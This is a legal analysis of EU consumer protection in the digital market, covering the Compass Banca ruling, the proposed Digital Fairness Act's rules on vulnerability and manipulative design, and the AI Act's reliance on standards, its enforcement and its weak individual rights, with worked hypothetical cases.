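In November 2024 the Court of Justice decided *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), a case about an Italian lender that sold personal loans together with unrelated insurance. The Court kept the definition of the average consumer but held that it does not exclude that cognitive biases may impair a person's decisions. It also held that offering the two products together is not always an aggressive practice. A lawyer can now argue that even a reasonably careful person may fall for a particular design. The judgment still falls well short of the 2021 report, because the law continues to assume a consumer who can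 look after herself.

The European Commission had published its "fitness check" of consumer law a month earlier. The check evaluated three directives, including those on unfair terms and unfair practices, for the period 2017 to 2023. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it found that the directives were still necessary and that their broad principles worked, but that gaps and legal uncertainty significantly affected consumers and businesses.

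The Commission responded by proposing the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), the Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer losses a year, including the value of lost time.

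The proposal adopts part of the argument about vulnerability. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) compares the old and new wording of Article 5(3). Besides disability, age and credulity, the new text includes any "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances, as well as belonging to a category, can make a consumer vulnerable. But the proposal still treats vulnerability as an exception. The Commission keeps the general clause and, in places, still distinguishes between average and vulnerable consumers.

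Article 10 comes closer to the idea of asymmetry. It forbids traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their behaviour. It protects all consumers and applies to every trader with an online interface, whereas a similar rule in the Digital Services Act applies only to platforms. Any breach is automatically unfair. A new blacklist contains ten deceptive designs, such as fake notifications, and the Commission could add others without a new law.

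Article 10 still judges a design by its likely effect on consumers' choices. Albert and colleagues had criticised the Digital Services Act for this in May 2026. In their view, the harm lies in the whole design of a service that works for the company and against the user, even if no single decision can be shown to result from manipulation.

The rules on personalisation are narrower. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 bans advertising based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data such as health data. Article 13 bans personalised prices based on profiling only when they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows, with the same certainty, that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Other adults would have to rely on the general rules.

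It is less clear how far the proposal shifts the burden of proof. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the Commission had sought views on reversing the burden where consumers or authorities have disproportionate difficulty obtaining evidence. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC asked that businesses prove compliance once consumers signal possible misconduct. The German e-commerce association bevh, which opposes the proposal, says in *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (APA-OTS, 2026) that traders will have to prove they did not know that a target group included vulnerable customers. Even if this reading is right, the reversal would cover only what the company knew about its audience. A consumer would still have to show how the design or the timing worked.

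Public enforcement could partly make up for this. The Commission could investigate widespread infringements and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Its investigators would need a reversed burden of proof less than consumers do, because they would have access to the company's internal documents.

### An offer timed to a weak moment

Suppose a 34-year-old woman uses a free meditation app. The company's model predicts that she is most likely to buy something after midnight, following several short, interrupted sessions. At 1 a.m., after a series of such sessions, the app shows her a €60 yearly subscription with a one-tap payment button. The price and terms are accurate, and she buys it.

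Her case is weak under the 2005 Directive. Nothing in the offer is false. She is neither very young nor infirm, so a court would normally ask how an average consumer would have reacted. After *Compass Banca*, she can argue that an ordinary person decides badly when tired. She can also argue that the company used undue influence, but she could have closed the window. The Directive treats knowingly exploiting a serious misfortune as a sign of aggression, but a bad night may not be serious enough, and the company may know only that its model predicted a sale. Above all, she cannot show that the company chose the moment.

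Under the 2024 proposals, the consumer or a consumer organisation would need some indication of exploitation, such as a comparison of test accounts in which only restless users received offers after midnight. The company would then have to explain how it makes these offers. If it sends everyone the same offer on the thirtieth day, it can easily show this and would probably win. If its records show that the model screened for signs of distress because distressed people buy more, the company would have exploited digital asymmetry.

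The Digital Fairness Act would give her a better case than the Directive but a less certain one than Micklitz and his co-authors intended.

| Question | Directive of 2005 | Proposals of 2021 and 2024 | Digital Fairness Act as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she count as vulnerable? | Probably not | Yes, like any user | Only if her circumstances were grave enough |
| What would make the offer unfair? | Undue influence or a lack of professional diligence | Exploiting digital asymmetry | Manipulation through the interface, or profiling with sensitive data |
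| Who has to prove how the timing worked? | She does | The company, once there is an indication | Probably she or an authority |
| What if the price was also personal? | The company must disclose this | The same test of exploitation applies | Banned if harm is likely and the company knows she is vulnerable |

Her best argument would rest on Article 10, though a court would first have to decide whether choosing the time of an offer is part of "operating" an interface. If the model had inferred that she was depressed, the company would have used health data, and Article 12 would forbid the targeting whoever she was. Tiredness alone would hardly count as health data. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. That ban would have fitted her case more directly, but Article 12 does not include it.

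### The debate over the idea and the law

If every consumer is vulnerable, the word may no longer help a judge tell one case from another. All advertisers try to reach people when they are likely to buy, and every online shop knows more about its software than its customers do. The report responds by moving the question from the consumer to the company. A court would ask whether the company used its knowledge and control against the woman, rather than whether she belongs to a weak group. This answers half of the objection, because it explains how a universal concept can still support a legal test, but the test then depends on the meaning of "exploit". It is easy to apply to the meditation app that looks for distress, and harder to apply to an app that has simply learned that people buy more in the evening. A blacklist can settle only the practices its drafters anticipated.

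In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, a statement for the technology trade association CCIA Europe, Peters (2026) makes a related complaint about the Commission's text. Peters argues that the wider definition of vulnerable consumers is vague, and that companies might have to monitor users and process sensitive data to find out who is in financial distress or has an addiction, although data protection law requires them to collect as little as possible. Articles 12 and 13 partly address this, since they do not oblige traders to process extra data to identify minors or vulnerable people.

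The objection is stronger against the Commission's compromise than against the 2021 report. A rule that protects only vulnerable people gives a company a reason to find out who they are. To comply with a rule that forbids exploiting anyone, the company only has to examine its own design and the purposes for which it uses the data it already holds.

A reversed burden of proof may also be unfair to traders, who might have to prove a negative. The bevh warns that traders will give up targeted messages when in doubt, even those that customers would want. Requiring a prior indication is a reasonable answer, because the trader then has to explain only one specific pattern and already holds the records needed to do so. The broader version in the 2026 brief is harder to defend on this point.

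CCIA Europe and DIGITALEUROPE, another industry association, also want the EU to enforce existing law before adding to it. Deceptive design, for example, already falls under several laws that authorities do not apply consistently. Supporters of new rules can cite a 2022 Commission study, mentioned in BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, which found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps. That figure supports either view, since it could result from poor enforcement or from gaps in the law. Albert and colleagues reply more specifically that the Digital Services Act gives consumers no concrete rights against platforms over manipulative design, and that platforms largely avoided the subject in three rounds of mandatory risk assessments. If lack of proof holds enforcement back, reversing the burden of proof is itself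 an enforcement measure.

Others would rather close specific gaps than rebuild the law around a new concept. Germany's consumer advisory council preferred this course in January 2026. Christoph Busch, a law professor in Osnabrück, praises the Commission's proposal on similar grounds in a collection of expert reactions, *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026). He calls it the biggest reform of consumer law in 20 years and says it covers matters the Digital Services Act and the AI Act leave out, such as virtual currencies in games and AI shopping agents. Specific rules are easier for companies to follow and for authorities to apply. Albert and colleagues reply that such practices result from a business model that profits from users' time and attention, so companies will replace a banned design with a new one. The Commission's power to extend the blacklist only reduces this risk,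 because each addition comes after the practice has spread.

Addictive design illustrates the difference between the two approaches. Article 17 of the proposal would mostly require companies to let users switch off features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The Commission considered having them off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen also argued that many adults like some of these features, such as the "streaks" that reward daily language practice. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the law again leaves people to protect themselves against designs that companies test and profit from. The research on control in the 2021 report supports her objection, since it suggests that an off switch can reassure people without making them safer.

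Parliament and the Council must now negotiate the text, and some members of Parliament already reject the division between average and vulnerable consumers. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, quotes the social democrat Christel Schaldemose, who told the consumer protection committee that most people can be deceived online and that "we are all at risk".

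## The AI Act and the displacement of consumer law, 2021 to 2026

By the time the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, the EU had already adopted most of its other digital laws, including the AI Act in 2024. Micklitz had objected to this order since 2021. With various co-authors, he argues that the EU's recent laws on data, platforms and AI are displacing consumer law. These laws now govern much of what companies do to consumers, but they give consumers few rights they can use themselves.

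### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates AI systems much as older EU laws regulate machines or toys. It bans a few practices outright, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm. It allows "high-risk" systems under strict conditions. Such systems include AI safety components in certain regulated products and stand-alone systems for listed uses such as marking exams, sorting job applications and scoring borrowers. Chatbots and deepfakes mainly have to meet transparency rules, and companies may adopt voluntary codes for most other systems. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have their own chapter, which the Commission enforces.

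Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The provider must manage risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make sure people can oversee the system. The deployer, the business that uses the system, has fewer duties. In lending, the provider may be a software company and the deployer a bank.

The Act states these duties broadly. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Harmonised standards, written by the European bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI at the Commission's request, are meant to supply the detail. Providers who follow them are presumed to comply with the law. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems then certify their own compliance, without an outside check, and attach the CE mark also used on toys. National market surveillance authorities can inspect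 the systems later.

### A gap in the new digital laws

Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commission proposed the AI Act, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and a law on data sharing. In *The Regulatory Gap*, an addendum to the BEUC report on digital asymmetry, Helberger, Micklitz and Rott (2021) examined what the four proposals would do for consumers. They found that none of the drafts treated vulnerability as something that affects everyone.

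The word "consumer" appeared five times in the AI Act proposal, four times in the explanatory memorandum and never in an article. "User" meant a business or public body that operated the system, so the term did not cover people the system assessed. Helberger and colleagues knew of no plan to revise consumer law alongside the new laws. The Commission was only updating its guidelines on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and its memorandum assumed that existing law could deal with other forms of manipulation.

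The EU could correct such neglect later, unless the new laws prevented it. All four aimed at full harmonisation, which stops member states from adding stricter rules on the same subject. The Court of Justice had read the Product Liability Directive this way in 2002, which angered national governments. The draft AI Act banned manipulation only where it caused physical or psychological harm. It was unclear whether a member state could still ban manipulative systems that caused only financial loss.

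The final Act removed much of this worry. Article 2(9) leaves other EU rules on consumer protection intact, although it is less explicit about stricter national rules. The ban on manipulation also covers other significant harm, which Micklitz and Sartor (2024), in *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI*, take to include economic harm. The Commission was therefore free to update consumer law, but it did not propose a general reform until the Digital Fairness Act.

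The 2021 study also criticised all four drafts for giving consumers and their organisations no right to sue. Helberger and colleagues argued that national courts could allow such claims anyway. In *Muñoz* (2002), the Court of Justice let a trader sue a competitor for breaching EU quality standards for table grapes, which public inspectors were supposed to enforce. It reasoned that private lawsuits made the standards more effective. The same reasoning could apply to AI, but a consumer would first have to persuade a court that it does.

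### Private standards and fundamental rights

The AI Act's reliance on standards goes back to 1985, when the EU adopted its "New Approach" to product regulation. Legislation would set general requirements, such as safety, and private standards bodies would work out the technical detail. In *The Role of Standards in Future EU Digital Policy Legislation*, Micklitz (2023) studied whether this method could be transferred to AI. BEUC and ANEC, the organisation that represents consumers in European standard-setting, commissioned the study. He conducted 20 interviews with people from the Commission, standards bodies, consumer groups and companies, including Microsoft.

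Micklitz considers the New Approach relatively successful for product safety because the Product Liability Directive of 1985 gave injured people a claim against manufacturers, a general product safety law followed in 1992, and consumers gained a voice in standard-setting through ANEC in 1995. Engineers also had a workable idea of "foreseeable use", under which manufacturers had to consider how people would really handle a product, including their likely mistakes.

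Even so, the method had serious weaknesses. Between 2001 and 2010, the company PIP sold hundreds of thousands of unapproved breast implants. Certification bodies then had no duty to monitor a manufacturer after certifying it and no explicit power to inspect it unannounced. Micklitz and Sartor find the AI Act unclear on unannounced inspections too. Where the Act requires an outside certifier, it provides for periodic audits but does not specify whether the company must be told of them in advance.

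Foreseeable use is much harder to establish for AI than for a toy, whose designer can imagine most of what a child might do with it. ChatGPT, in Micklitz's example, might replace a financial adviser, a doctor, a lawyer or a teacher, and each use carries different risks. The technical experts he interviewed doubted that anyone could define the possible uses in advance. He still wanted the standards bodies to try, because a system's effect on people depends on where and how someone uses it.

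Respect for fundamental rights cannot be tested the way a laboratory tests whether a cable overheats, because no single measurement can show whether a credit score is fair. Micklitz and Sartor point out that researchers have developed several statistical measures of fairness, which can give incompatible results. Choosing one is a political and legal decision. According to Micklitz, the standards bodies were poorly equipped for such decisions and not keen to make them. The Commission had requested ten AI standards, but its documents referred to fundamental rights less often and more vaguely the closer they came to the actual standards.

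The European standards bodies also started late. By 2023, the international organisations ISO and IEC had jointly adopted 17 AI standards and were working on 27 more. Many of the experts involved would also write the European standards, and some leading figures proposed relabelling the international texts with minor changes. Drafting the European standards took longer than the Commission had expected, and in November 2025 it proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready.

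Micklitz thinks that industry has most of the expertise and that there is no alternative to working with it, so he does not want the state to write the standards itself. He proposes a "Standardisation Governance Act" to change who takes part and what the standards may cover. ANEC would have the same legal status as the standards bodies, where it could take part but not vote, and independent technical groups could join the work. The Commission could not request a standard likely to undermine ultimate human control of an AI system. A public board, with equal numbers of lawyers and technical experts, would test each standard against fundamental rights. It would replace the consultants who check standards for the Commission, whose names and exact tasks are not public.

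Equal status would help ANEC only if ANEC could afford to use it. An estimate from around 2000 put the cost of developing one standard at about €1 million. Companies pay for their experts because they expect to profit from the result, while consumer groups depend on EU funding. Micklitz therefore also asks for secure funding for consumer groups, possibly from industry, provided that it does not compromise their independence.

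### Many rules and many authorities

After the Act became law, Micklitz and Sartor asked who would make companies obey it. A company has to consult several layers of rules to find out what the Act requires.

| Layer | Who writes it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The Act and the Commission's supplementary acts | EU legislature and Commission | Binding |
| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies | Voluntary, but following them creates a presumption of compliance |
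| Common specifications | Commission | Fill gaps where standards are late or inadequate |
| Guidelines and benchmarks | Mainly the Commission | Not binding |
| Codes of conduct and practice | Mainly industry, with official encouragement | Mostly voluntary |

All these layers refer to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". This is the lowest of three levels of knowledge in German and European safety law, below "state of science and technology" and "state of the science". A provider of credit-scoring software could therefore use the accepted industry test for bias even if researchers had published a better one. Micklitz and Sartor were surprised that neither the European Parliament nor civil society groups had objected.

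They also say that the Act addresses only a system's intended purpose and leaves out other foreseeable uses. This is an overstatement, because the provider's risk assessment must also cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse". *The Regulatory Gap* had already noted this rule in the draft Act.

Enforcement is just as fragmented. Each of the 27 member states must have at least one market surveillance authority and one authority that oversees certifiers, for a total of at least 54. The real number will probably be much higher, since the EU's existing list of market surveillance authorities contains more than 1,000 bodies. Consumer agencies, which enforce the rules on unfair terms and practices in 25 member states, have no formal place in this structure. If a manipulative AI shopping assistant breached both the AI Act and consumer law, different authorities might investigate it without working together.

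Micklitz and Sartor write that the Act privatises both the making and the enforcement of law within a broad public framework. This privatisation is incomplete, because authorities can still demand documents, inspect companies and order changes. The Commission had promised that strong enforcement after a product's release would make up for light checks before it. Micklitz and Sartor call this combination "more wishful thinking than complex realities". Many authorities lack staff and expertise, a few countries do most of the work, and governments disagree about when a risk justifies action. Micklitz and Sartor admit that little empirical research exists, and some of their evidence comes from a study of product safety in the early 1990s.

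The checks are also weakest where there is the least experience to draw on. An AI component in a medical device may need an outside assessment because the device already does, whereas the provider of a new credit-scoring system does its own assessment. The Commission's reason was that certifiers knew product safety well, but expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. That justified a cautious start, but it also meant that public authorities would face the same shortage.

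### Using AI to enforce the AI Act

Since EU law leaves each country to organise its own authorities, Micklitz and Sartor suggest giving all these authorities better tools. AI could test other systems for errors and bias, search technical documentation and help authorities exchange information. It could also flag legally required information missing from a company's documents. Shared tools would particularly help countries with small authorities. Companies could use similar software to prepare their documents more cheaply.

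CLAUDETTE is their model, but they name two limits to the comparison. First, CLAUDETTE examines only language, so it can flag an unfair clause in a privacy policy but cannot detect whether the company keeps its promises. Second, it analyses documents that anyone can download, whereas the technical documentation for a high-risk system is confidential. Consumer organisations therefore cannot check that documentation, and the provider who writes it may leave out doubtful practices.

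Language models have improved greatly since 2024, but reading documents better does not solve either problem. If a provider uses one model to write the documentation and an authority uses another to check it, the documentation may be perfect even though the system is faulty. Authorities would have to test the systems themselves, as Micklitz and Sartor also recommend. CLAUDETTE's experts could also rely on case law, whereas the AI Act is too new to have a comparable body of decisions for training. Micklitz and Sartor suggest that authorities pool their cases, which would help once there are enough of them.

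They want public institutions to fund such tools and make them available to consumer groups and citizens as well as authorities. This continues Micklitz's argument from 2017 that software should help people monitor businesses. The tools would give consumers some organised countervailing power against the companies that write the rules and certify their own products. But software cannot provide access to confidential files, so the law would have to grant it.

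### The displacement thesis

Micklitz's later articles place the AI Act in a longer history. In *The price to pay for pick-a-pack dependency* (2025), Micklitz traces the problem to the 1980s, when the EU used consumer protection to make its internal market more legitimate. This link allowed the EU to build a large body of consumer law that influenced other countries, but it also made that law dependent on market policy. Now that the EU is building a digital market, he writes, the new legislation is "about to overrule and undermine" the older consumer rules.

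Domurath and Micklitz (2024) are less gloomy in a slightly earlier article. In *EU Digital Private Law*, they argue that the digital laws are dismantling existing private law but also creating a new order. They divide this order into constitutional principles, rules for the market as a whole, and rules for dealings between individual parties. Its aims include equal access, non-discrimination, freedom from manipulation and fair terms. In this account, consumer protection partly survives in a different form.

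Helberger and colleagues describe that change of form in their 2025 editorial. Older consumer law gave buyers rights against sellers, while the new laws regulate how companies design the marketplace and deal with authorities. Consumers "are hardly afforded any direct rights" against platforms and developers, and their main recourse is to complain to an agency. Helberger and colleagues treat the idea that digital legislation is dissolving or replacing consumer law as a hypothesis for debate.

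They also observe that political priorities have changed. The first von der Leyen Commission presented the digital laws as protection for citizens, whereas the second puts more weight on competition and innovation. Its AI Continent Action Plan mentions innovation 62 times and consumers once. A word count is weak evidence of policy, but the Commission also withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to help people harmed by AI.

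The strongest version of the thesis, that the new laws would legally block consumer law, does not fit the final AI Act. The Digital Fairness Act also shows that the Commission is still willing to legislate for consumers. The narrower claim about direct rights can be tested on a particular case.

### A refused loan

Suppose that all the duties in the 2024 AI Act are in force, and a bank refuses a woman a €10,000 loan because a scoring system predicts that she will not repay it. The software company itself certified the system. The Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, so the bank must tell her that it uses such a system.

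She can complain under Article 85 to the market surveillance authority, which for a bank will normally be the financial supervisor. The authority must take her complaint into account and can investigate the system. It does not have to reconsider her loan, and the Act does not entitle her to any particular result.

Article 86 gives her an individual right to ask the bank what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. She might learn, for example, that the system counted a debt she had already paid. But the Act gives her no right to a new decision. For that she would turn to consumer law, which is supposedly disappearing but here gives her the more useful right. Under the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, a borrower assessed by automated means can ask the lender for human intervention and a review of the decision.

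A consumer organisation could act for her and others under Article 110, which brings the AI Act within the EU's rules on representative actions. The organisation must have official approval, and the breach must affect consumers' collective interests. One refused loan would hardly be enough, so the organisation would need evidence of a pattern, such as lower scores for everyone from certain districts. The best evidence would be in the provider's technical documentation, which the organisation has no general right to see.

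Damages are the weakest point. The AI Act gives consumers no right to claim compensation. The Product Liability Directive, revised in 2024, now covers software but does not compensate purely financial loss or discrimination. The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in claims under national law. Without it, a consumer has to rely on other rules, such as those on discrimination or data protection, and may have to show how the system reached its result.

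"Hardly any direct rights" is therefore a fair description of the AI Act, though not of EU law as a whole. The loan applicant has a right to an explanation and can start an investigation, but her chances of getting the loan or compensation depend on other laws.

### The case for product-safety methods

Individual rights also have limits that the Act's approach avoids. Most people who receive a low credit score will not ask why, and few could recognise a fault in the training data. A check before release can protect all of them, including those who never complain. Market surveillance authorities can demand the full technical documentation and, under certain conditions, the source code, which an ordinary claimant would struggle to obtain. The system must also keep logs so that investigators can reconstruct what it did.

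Standards can help in the same way. They can tell small companies what to test and give authorities a common method for comparing systems. Parliament and the Council could hardly write such methods into a law and revise them every time the technology changed. Micklitz accepts this, so he wants to reform standard-setting rather than abolish it.

The final Act also addressed some of the criticism. Besides the rights in Articles 85, 86 and 110, Parliament secured a requirement that certain deployers assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. The ban on exploiting vulnerability now covers people's social and economic situation as well as age and disability. Helberger and colleagues acknowledge that the Act recognises more forms of vulnerability than traditional consumer law did, for example among migrants and people living in poverty.

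These are real gains, but they depend on the provider testing its system honestly or an authority discovering that it has not. In product safety, manufacturers had a further reason to be careful, because they had to compensate anyone injured by a defective product. Micklitz warned in 2023 that the EU was promoting AI before it had a comparable safety net. The revised Product Liability Directive has since provided one for physical injury and damage to property. A bank customer turned down by a faulty system still has no equivalent claim against the company that built it.
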